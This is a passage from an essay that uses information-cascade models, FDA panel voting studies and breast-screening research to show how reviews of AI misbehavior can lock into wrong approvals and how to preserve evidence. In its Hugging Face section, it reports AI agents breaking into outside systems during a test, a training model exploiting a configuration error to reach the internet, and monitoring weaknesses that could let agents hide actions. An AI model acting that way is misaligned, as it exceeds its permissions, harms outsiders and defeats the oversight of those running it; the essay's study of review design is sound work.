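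The finding reopens the question but doesn't settle it. If the next reviewer approves, the cascade of approval resumes. Two refusals in a row start a cascade of refusal, while a refusal followed by an approval returns the reviewers to where they were just after the finding. The chance that they end up refusing is 62 percent if the misbehavior is unacceptable and 11 percent if it is acceptable, so a correct consensus can also be overturned, though less often.

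A weaker finding would also work. The second reviewer may have approved on a coin flip, which makes that approval weaker evidence, so a finding that is right 57 percent of the time is enough to make the next reviewer rely on their own tests again. If reviewers instead follow their own tests when the evidence is tied, both approvals reflect test results, and the finding has to be as accurate as the tests.

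Occasional public findings therefore help a great deal over a long sequence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated their effect in 1992 for evidence that is 75 percent accurate, with a small chance of a finding before each decision. Without any findings, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time. With an average of one finding per thousand decisions, the figure is 86 percent, and with ten it is 98 percent. The calculation assumes that the findings have independent errors, so ten reports based on one flawed test would help much less.

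Bikhchandani and colleagues give hybrid corn as a possible real case of a cascade that broke. Iowa farmers interviewed in the 1940s had waited an average of nine years to plant it after first hearing of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it likely that a cascade of rejection ended when more information about the corn's effectiveness arrived. It is also possible that each farmer was waiting for proof independently of the others.

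### Why the timing matters

In the example where the first reviewer was slightly better informed, everyone was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for late reviewers when all were equally accurate. Releasing a public finding that is right 71 percent of the time before the first review has the same effect, so everyone is again right 71 percent of the time. If the finding comes out after a cascade has started, much later reviewers are right about 84 percent of the time.

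An early public finding stops reviewers from acting on their own tests, so later reviewers never learn what those tests showed. A finding made public after a cascade has begun only adds evidence, because the reviewers' decisions have already stopped revealing their test results. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that once a cascade has begun among equally well informed people, all of them welcome public information.

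Even a nearly worthless public finding can do harm if it comes before the first decision. In another of their examples, private evidence can be poor, middling or good, and the first person adopts unless it is poor. If a public notice that is right 51 percent of the time is unfavorable, a first person with middling evidence rejects instead, so a rejection no longer shows that the evidence was poor. Averaged over favorable and unfavorable notices, the second person's expected gain falls by about a quarter, even though that person can read the notice too.

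Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded that health authorities should not always rush out noisy results. Early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol set off a fad, a contrary study ended it, and a later study found the bran moderately effective. But compelling evidence, such as that on smoking, is likely to benefit everyone even when it comes early. Their argument therefore gives no reason to hold back strong evidence that an AI system is dangerous.

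A late finding can also strengthen the consensus. If a favorable result with 70 percent accuracy came out during the approval cascade, the public belief would rise from 75 to 88 percent, and reviewers would then need two unfavorable findings before they used their own tests again.

### Agreement that hardens

Sanctions produce the opposite pattern. If every approver would hold a refusal against a colleague, each new approver adds to the penalty for refusing. Evidence about the misbehavior does little to help, because the reviewers may already privately agree that it is unacceptable. News about other people can still break this kind of consensus. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the economist Timur Kuran's point that people become more willing to oppose a government openly once they believe it will fall. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" to show each other how many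 shared their concern were relying on a similar effect.

Redundancy neglect also makes agreement harder to break. In the earlier example, naive reviewers needed nine unfavorable public findings after ten approvals, while rational reviewers needed one. After a hundred approvals, naive reviewers would need 99, while rational reviewers would still need one. A public finding that would have changed naive reviewers' minds early on may have no effect a few months later.

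### A better informed newcomer

A reviewer with stronger evidence can break a cascade without publishing it. At p = 0.7 with coin flips, a newcomer whose tests are more than about 75 percent accurate will refuse after an unfavorable result, whatever the earlier verdicts. If the newcomer's tests are 90 percent accurate and everyone knows it, a refusal lowers the public belief from 75 to 25 percent. Later reviewers at p = 0.7 will then refuse even if their own tests are favorable, so a new cascade begins at once. Refusal is then right about 75 percent of the time, as approval seemed to be before the newcomer arrived.

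For a better-informed newcomer to break a wrong consensus, others have to know that the newcomer is better informed. In their general model, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that if someone leaves a cascade when nobody in that position should, later people draw the same conclusion as if that person had followed the crowd. If this carries over to AI reviews, an outside evaluator with unusually deep access will change few minds unless later reviewers understand how deep the access was.

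A person with ordinary evidence can also break a cascade if they see the decisions of two groups. If two approvals started a cascade in one company and two refusals started one in another, someone who sees both records is back at even odds and will follow their own tests. If both companies can see that person's decision, it may break one of the two cascades.

### When the right answer may have changed

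The possibility that circumstances have changed can break a cascade, even if they haven't. In an example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, private evidence is 90 percent accurate and a hundred people have already decided. Before the next person decides, there is a 10 percent chance that the right answer is redrawn, with both answers equally likely. Half of the redraws leave the answer the same, so the chance that it changes is 5 percent.

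In a cascade of adoption, the public belief that adopting is right is 94 percent, and someone with contrary evidence would still adopt. The possibility that the right answer changed after the 100th person lowers that belief to just under 90 percent. Contrary evidence now brings the estimate to 48.8 percent, so a 101st person who has it rejects. If the 102nd person also has contrary evidence, a cascade of rejection begins. The chance of a reversal at this point is 9.35 percent, nearly twice the chance that the right answer has changed, and later reversals would add to it.

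Most of these reversals are improvements. Of the 9.35 points, about 3.8 come from people following a real change, and about 4.6 from people leaving a cascade that had been wrong from the start. Only 0.9 come from people abandoning an answer that was right and still is. The doubt helps because it lets people use evidence they had been ignoring.

Cascades are harder to break when people have less accurate evidence. At an accuracy of p = 0.7, the next reviewer goes back to relying on their own tests only if the chance of a real change exceeds about 10 percent. This is one reason it matters whether reviewers see a new AI model as a minor update or a new generation.

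If the correct answer can change at any time, cascades still form but don't last. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit this result to Giuseppe Moscarini, Marco Ottaviani and Lones Smith (1998). For example, if p is 0.7 and the answer has a 1 percent chance of changing between one reviewer and the next, two initial approvals lead the next 26 reviewers to approve as well. The early evidence is then so out of date that the 29th reviewer relies on their own tests.

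### Learning from outcomes

A wrong consensus can also break when people see how earlier decisions turned out. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible case of a wrong cascade correcting itself in a New Mexico village, where hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of the village's 84 growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

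Cao, Han and Hirshleifer showed that a group can lock in the wrong choice even when everyone sees the payoffs of all past choices. As in the Cao and Hirshleifer model described earlier, this happens because nobody sees how an untried option would have done.

Suppose developers choose in turn between two monitoring methods. Method A is known to catch 70 percent of misbehavior. Method B catches either 90 or 40 percent, with equal probability, and each developer has private evidence about B that is right 70 percent of the time. If the first developer's evidence is unfavorable, they choose A. The second developer infers from this choice that the first had unfavorable evidence, so even if their own evidence is favorable, the chance that B is the better method is only one half. B would then catch 65 percent on average, less than A's 70 percent, so the second developer also chooses A, as does every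 developer after that.

Every developer sees A catch 70 percent, as expected, and learns nothing about B. If B is better, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody ever tries it. If the first developer's evidence had favored B, that developer would have tried it and everyone would have seen the result.

### Harms that are rare and severe

When reviewers wrongly approve an AI system, its outcomes may not reveal the mistake for a long time. Suppose acceptable systems never cause a disaster and unacceptable ones each have a 1 percent chance of causing one per year of use. If twenty systems with the same misbehavior are used for three years, there is a 55 percent chance of no disaster even if the misbehavior is unacceptable.

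Three quiet years then raise the public belief that it is acceptable from 75 to 85 percent. The inference is reasonable, and the gain is smaller than one favorable result from a test with 70 percent accuracy would give. But the consensus is no longer fragile. If someone now publishes one unfavorable finding and the next reviewer's own tests are also unfavorable, the odds that it is acceptable are still just above even, and the reviewer approves.

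A disaster would end the consensus immediately, but only after the harm was done. Smaller incidents can give an earlier warning. If unacceptable systems also had a 10 percent chance per year of a visible near miss, the chance of seeing none in those three years would be about 0.2 percent. A near miss helps only if people treat it as a warning, and the engineers who accepted the damaged booster seals had stopped doing that.

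### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity abilities, the AI agents acted on their own and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI officials were "caught unaware", according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach that month.

OpenAI's August 18 response, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check the models' behavior and its own safeguards. The company also moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

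A broken cascade would look much like this, with confidence giving way to caution within weeks. But weak evidence can break a cascade, and the evidence here was strong. Sam Altman said a member of the security team told him they had never seen anything like it in their career, and that nobody else had either.

Strong evidence can overturn well-supported beliefs as well as poorly supported ones. Suppose the breach was a thousand times as likely if OpenAI's containment was inadequate as if it was adequate. Staff who were 97.8 percent sure the containment was adequate, based on one informative approval as in the five-board example, would drop to 4 percent. Staff who were 99.92 percent sure, based on five independent favorable tests, would drop to 57 percent. If approval required 90 percent confidence, both groups would pause. We therefore can't tell from the pause how much evidence supported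 the earlier confidence.

Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the pause to the breach and also to OpenAI's finding that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability.

What happened next fits the models where checking takes effort better than the basic model. In those models, confident people don't check until a shock makes checking worthwhile. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If much of that activity took place before July, the evidence was already available to anyone who looked. But one overconfident team could behave the same way without copying anybody.

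California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, offered a harsher explanation when he sued OpenAI in November. The Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber reported his claim in *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had chosen to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. According to ITPro, Bonta called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Altman rejected his description. If Bonta is right, the case was not a cascade, because people in a cascade sincerely believe the behavior is probably acceptable.

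### Whether the change lasted

The pauses were short. After the August pause, a model in training used a configuration error on September 20 to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access. The second incident showed that the repairs after the first were incomplete, but this time OpenAI halted work over a much smaller breach.

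The new safeguards lasted longer. According to IT之家's summary of OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk, the company still kept frontier training off the live internet and had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence of good behavior during training slows releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. These are the company's own descriptions. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified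 this.

OpenAI gave outsiders less access than it had promised. Altman said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but many safety researchers considered the November program far more limited, Boise State Public Radio reported. thezvi welcomed the program but thought it looked like a retreat from that pledge.

By late November, OpenAI was training and releasing models again, under stricter controls than before July. In the cascade models, a lasting change would also mean that reviewers kept acting on their own test results after the shock had faded. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which suggests that test results still affected its decisions two months after the breach.

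Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were meanwhile defending the company's practice of releasing models in stages. Altman argued that some risks appear only when a system is exposed to the outside world, and Brockman said that the most frightening course would be to prevent any such exposure until the system was finished. This argument for learning from outcomes is stronger for harms that are frequent and small enough to correct than for harms that are rare and severe. The July breach happened during an internal test, so OpenAI learned some things from contact with the outside world before any planned release.

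## How to arrange reviews so that evidence is not lost

Shocks such as the Hugging Face breach can break a wrong consensus, but only after the harm is done. Organizations can make one less likely to form by changing what reviewers see before they decide and what they pass on afterward. Drug regulators and breast-screening services have tried some of these changes and measured the results. Those studies and the economic models don't deal with AI, so applying them to AI reviews is an inference.

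### Judging before looking

Reviewers can run their tests and write down a judgment before they read any earlier verdict. They can then read the earlier reviews and change their minds. In the basic model, the first judgment shows what the tests found even if the final verdict follows the earlier ones, so no evidence is lost. Pooling evidence in this way roughly halved the harm in the five-board example.

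*The Effect of Organizational Form on Information Flow and Decision Quality* (Slezak and Khanna, 2000) compares two ways for a firm to collect advice on a project: in a team, where employees announce their recommendations in turn, and in a hierarchy, where they report separately to a manager. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the model, employees also choose how much effort to put into evaluating the project. Team members tend to put in less because they can rely on what others found, and later speakers tend to copy earlier ones. A large enough bonus for individual accuracy stops the copying, but it can cost shareholders more than the cascades do.

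Separate reports prevent both problems if the employees don't talk to each other. Sometimes they will secretly share their recommendations, and the firm then has to police the separation. If policing costs the firm more than the cascades would, it does better with a team.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried a version of this remedy. It asks panels of outside experts to vote on difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Panel members used to vote aloud one after another, explaining their votes as they went, but in 2007 the panels began voting simultaneously. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommended the practice and cited Banerjee's 1992 paper on herding. Under this guidance, the chair first asks for every member's views. Members then vote at the same moment, and someone reads out the names and votes afterward. The FDA ruled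 out secret ballots because it wanted to know what each expert thought.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the switch to estimate how much panelists had copied one another before it. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were copied in this way, since a willing panelist copies only when the earlier votes disagree with their assessment. Temporary members were more likely to copy than regular ones.

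*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared 563 panel meetings from before and after the switch. In the table, a *boxed warning* is a prominent notice of severe side effects that the FDA requires at the start of a drug's package insert.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that ended in a unanimous vote | about 45% | 26% |
| Drugs the panel recommended for approval | 67.2% (78 of 116) | 72.1% (155 of 215) |
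| Recommended and approved drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |

After the switch, panels agreed less often and made fewer visible mistakes, without recommending fewer drugs. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and problems had less time to appear in drugs approved later. In an analysis that adjusted for time on the market, the drop in new boxed warnings was statistically significant, but the drop in withdrawals was not. There were only 11 withdrawals.

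Less copying explained only part of the fall in unanimous votes. After the switch, panels also discussed a wider range of topics, quieter members spoke more, and members put more of their questions to each other. This wider discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall. It may have developed because members could no longer wait to see how others voted and had to ask for their views beforehand. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, also found that discussion makes FDA panels significantly more accurate. Reviewers who never talked to each other would lose that benefit, so it seems better to separate them only until each has recorded a judgment.

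### Second readers in breast screening

Two readers examine each mammogram in the English breast-screening program, and some centers hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women at 43 centers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3 percent of the women whether or not they could see the first decision.

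Centers send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so if the second reader copies a false alarm, the woman's case usually doesn't get that check.

Cooper and colleagues did not randomly choose which centers hid decisions. At centers that hid them, even the first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled fewer women. The centers therefore differed in other ways, which may explain part of the result.

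The English second readers copied alarms but not reassurance, whereas the main worry in reviews of AI misbehavior is that reviewers will copy an earlier approval. Second readers may have copied some false reassurance in a Dutch program without a third reader, according to a study that Cooper and colleagues cite. Screening there caught 83 percent of cancers when the second reader judged blind and 76 percent when they could see the first decision. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

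Blinding can also fail because reviewers look at earlier judgments. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. Within an AI company, reviewers may hear of an approval in meetings or messages before they open the file. A dated first judgment would help only if reviewers also recorded what they had already heard.

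Reviewers who form their opinions independently may still give too much weight to whoever speaks first when they meet. Developers could check for this by copying the design of an earlier trial. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at a large machine-learning conference that measured how the opinion of the person who opens a discussion affects the decision on a paper.

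### Estimates and results instead of verdicts

Independent verdicts reveal little when reviewers already expect to approve. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that some misbehavior is acceptable, and one reviewer's tests are right 80 percent of the time and another's 70 percent. If they vote simultaneously, the weaker reviewer approves whatever the tests show, because even an unfavorable result leaves a 56 percent chance that the misbehavior is acceptable. The decision-maker learns only the stronger reviewer's result, and is right 80 percent of the time.

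If the stronger reviewer speaks first and reports a problem, the probability falls to 43 percent, and the weaker reviewer's verdict depends on their own tests. The decision-maker is then right 84.5 percent of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen used this kind of case in *Information Aggregation in Debate* to show that speaking in turn can beat voting simultaneously.

Asking reviewers for a probability as well as a verdict solves the problem without requiring them to speak in a particular order. In the earlier example with a 96 percent prior and a 90 percent approval bar, five boards approved everything, whether or not they could see each other's verdicts. If they also reported probabilities, a first board with an unfavorable result would still approve, but it would report 91 percent instead of the 98 percent it would report after a favorable result. A second board that saw this estimate and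 also got an unfavorable result would lower it to about 82 percent and refuse.

Estimates still lose evidence if the form rounds them too much, and readers may count the same evidence twice. Reviewers can prevent double counting by reporting one estimate from before their own tests and another from after. In the earlier example of a board reading three reports, each evaluator would have reported 83 percent and then 67 percent, so the board would have seen at once that each evaluator's own tests were unfavorable.

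A board can multiply the changes in odds from any number of evaluators without working out who read whose report. But it has to trust the estimates, and the evaluators' tests must not share a flaw.

Passing on the full test results gives later reviewers the most information and lets them look for flaws, but it takes a lot of time. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) assumed that it is difficult, or more accurately impossible, for everyone in an organization to share all their information and work through it together. In AI reviews, some of that information is also confidential. Two estimates take a minute to read, so they are a reasonable supplement for people who won't read the full results.

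### Who speaks first

Groups that must speak in turn have long worried about who goes first. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, heard the lesser judges first in capital cases. Justices of the US Supreme Court once voted from newest to most senior, largely to protect junior members from pressure. The idea is that junior members who speak first will give their own opinions, and senior members speaking later know enough to disagree.

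Ottaviani and Sørensen tested this in a model where experts want to look like good forecasters. In one of their examples, four experts have tests that are right 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 percent of the time. The odds of acceptability start even, and a favorable result multiplies them by 5/3, 9/5, 25/9 and 5, respectively. Suppose the three weaker experts have favorable results and the strongest has an unfavorable one. If everyone saw all the results, the odds would be 5 to 3 in favor, and the group would approve.

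If the junior members speak first, the first two approve and the odds rise to 3 to 1. An unfavorable result from the third expert would not quite cancel those odds, so this expert would approve whatever the tests showed, and the approval adds no evidence. The strongest expert's refusal then brings the odds down to 3 to 5, and the group wrongly refuses. If the strongest expert speaks third instead, the odds are 3 to 5 when the remaining expert's turn comes, and that expert's favorable result is enough for the group to approve.

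The chair can therefore skip anyone who would only copy and return to them at the end. This works for some groups, but no order is sure to work with five experts of nearly equal ability, because two matching verdicts start a cascade, as in the basic model. Changing the order would not solve the problem for review boards whose members have similar skills and use similar tests.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that replacing one member with a better informed one can make a committee's decisions worse, even if the chair chooses the best speaking order for the new group. Better evidence from an early speaker can discourage a later speaker from sharing their own.

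If each unit of log-odds accuracy costs the same for every reviewer, it is best to spend the whole budget on one expert. For the price of five tests that are each 70 percent accurate, one expert could have a test that is 98.6 percent accurate, while five reviewers with one 70 percent test each would reach the right majority verdict only 83.7 percent of the time. Real tests are unlikely to improve at such a steady price, and a single reviewer has nobody to catch a blind spot. Still, the result favors paying for one thorough investigation over several shallow ones.

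### Hiding the vote count

Arya, Glover and Mittendorf (2006), in *Hierarchical Reporting Aggregation and Information Cascades*, argued that a firm can sometimes preserve more information by passing less of it up the hierarchy. If a lower level forwards only its overall recommendation, the next level can't tell whether the vote was 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, so its members are less sure what to think and rely more on their own views.

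Suppose three analysts vote separately on whether to approve an AI system, using tests that are 70 percent accurate. A supervisor and then an executive each have evidence that is 80 percent accurate, and approval is initially as likely to be right as wrong. If the supervisor sees a 3 to 0 vote for approval, the odds that approval is right are about 12.7 to 1, and the supervisor approves whatever their own evidence shows. If the supervisor knows only that the majority favored approval, the odds are about 3.6 to 1, and unfavorable evidence would change their mind. When told only the majority result, the supervisor therefore always decides according to their own evidence, so the executive can tell from the decision what that evidence showed.

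Hiding the count helps only slightly. The executive is right 89.1 percent of the time if nobody passes on the count, and 88.7 percent of the time if everyone sees it. Hiding the count does harm if the supervisor's evidence is slightly weaker. At 75 percent accuracy, a supervisor who doesn't see the count would copy the majority every time, but one who sees it would use their own evidence after a 2 to 1 vote.

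The executive would also be right 89.1 percent of the time if they saw both the count and the supervisor's own result. Hiding the count is therefore useful mainly when an organization can't get supervisors to report their own findings.

### Reviewers who overrate their own evidence

Some people stick to their own judgment even when the record should persuade them otherwise. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argued that a group can benefit from having a few of them. Because they ignore the herd, their choices reveal their own information to others, but they also make more mistakes.

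The basic model showed the same trade-off when a third reviewer followed their own test. Suppose the third of five reviewers does this because they overrate their evidence, and everyone knows it. If tests are 70 percent accurate, the prior is even and reviewers trust their own tests at a tie, the third reviewer is right 70 percent of the time instead of 78.4 percent, but the fifth is right 83.7 percent instead of 81.9 percent. The fifth reviewer is then as accurate as if all five had published their test results.

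If only the last verdict counts, the group does better. If every verdict counts equally, five reviewers are too few to make up for the third reviewer's extra mistakes. Bernardo and Welch found that the best share of overconfident people depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are and how accurate everyone's evidence is.

Another approach is to appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the majority. The psychologist Irving Janis recommended this as a remedy for groupthink. A devil's advocate may raise a good argument that others missed, but their opposition alone isn't evidence, because they would have objected anyway. Recording reviewers' first judgments reveals the same evidence as an overconfident reviewer would, without requiring anyone to give a worse final verdict.

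### What current AI arrangements offer

Reviewers can add the most evidence if they see raw results or run their own tests, and form a judgment before learning the developer's conclusion. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier meet these conditions only in part. Anthropic's external reviewers run no new tests and already know that the chief executive has approved the report. The assessors embedded at OpenAI can run their own tests and could write down a judgment before asking what the company had concluded. However, OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports.

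Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It is the third state to regulate these developers' safety practices, after California and New York, but the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

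The law requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* says that auditors check whether a developer has complied with its own framework. This check does not assess whether a model's misbehavior is acceptable. If a framework required five reviews before a release and the last four reviewers copied the first, an auditor could still correctly report that the company had followed its framework.

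The audits could still help to preserve evidence. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law sets requirements for accessing, reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. If a developer's framework required reviewers to record a judgment before seeing earlier verdicts, an auditor could check that they had done so. Auditors would not check this at a company whose framework left the requirement out.

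Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators a more direct way to get evidence. It allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose AI model and to request access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation could produce new test results, but it would usually come after the developer had reached its own conclusion. The evaluators would therefore need to record a first judgment before reading the developer's case.

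### Who bears each mistake

Even with more evidence, a review needs a rule for what to do when reviewers disagree, and that rule determines which mistakes become more common. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. A second reader, who did not know the first reader's decision, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The other 530 had further tests but did not have cancer, about six for every extra cancer found.

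In that program, one reader's alarm was enough to recall a woman, much as one board's refusal could block a system in the five-board example. In England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements, centers recalled slightly fewer women when second readers worked blind (3.96 percent, compared with 4.16 percent when they did not) and found about as many cancers. So independent judgments need not lead to more false alarms if someone weighs the disagreements.

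In breast screening, the women who might benefit from an extra recall are also the ones who might be recalled needlessly, but in AI releases, wrong approvals and wrong refusals mostly affect different people. A wrong approval can harm users and outsiders who had no say. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had not agreed to. A wrong refusal costs the developer revenue and deprives customers of a useful product, though they may never find out what they missed.

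The two mistakes also have different consequences for different decision makers. A developer loses sales after every refusal but may pay for only part of the harm from a bad release, so it has a reason to set the approval bar too low. An outside reviewer gains nothing from sales, and a bad release could ruin their reputation, so they may set the bar too high. Wrong refusals are also hard to detect, for the reason given earlier, and the FDA study likewise measured errors only among drugs that reached the market.
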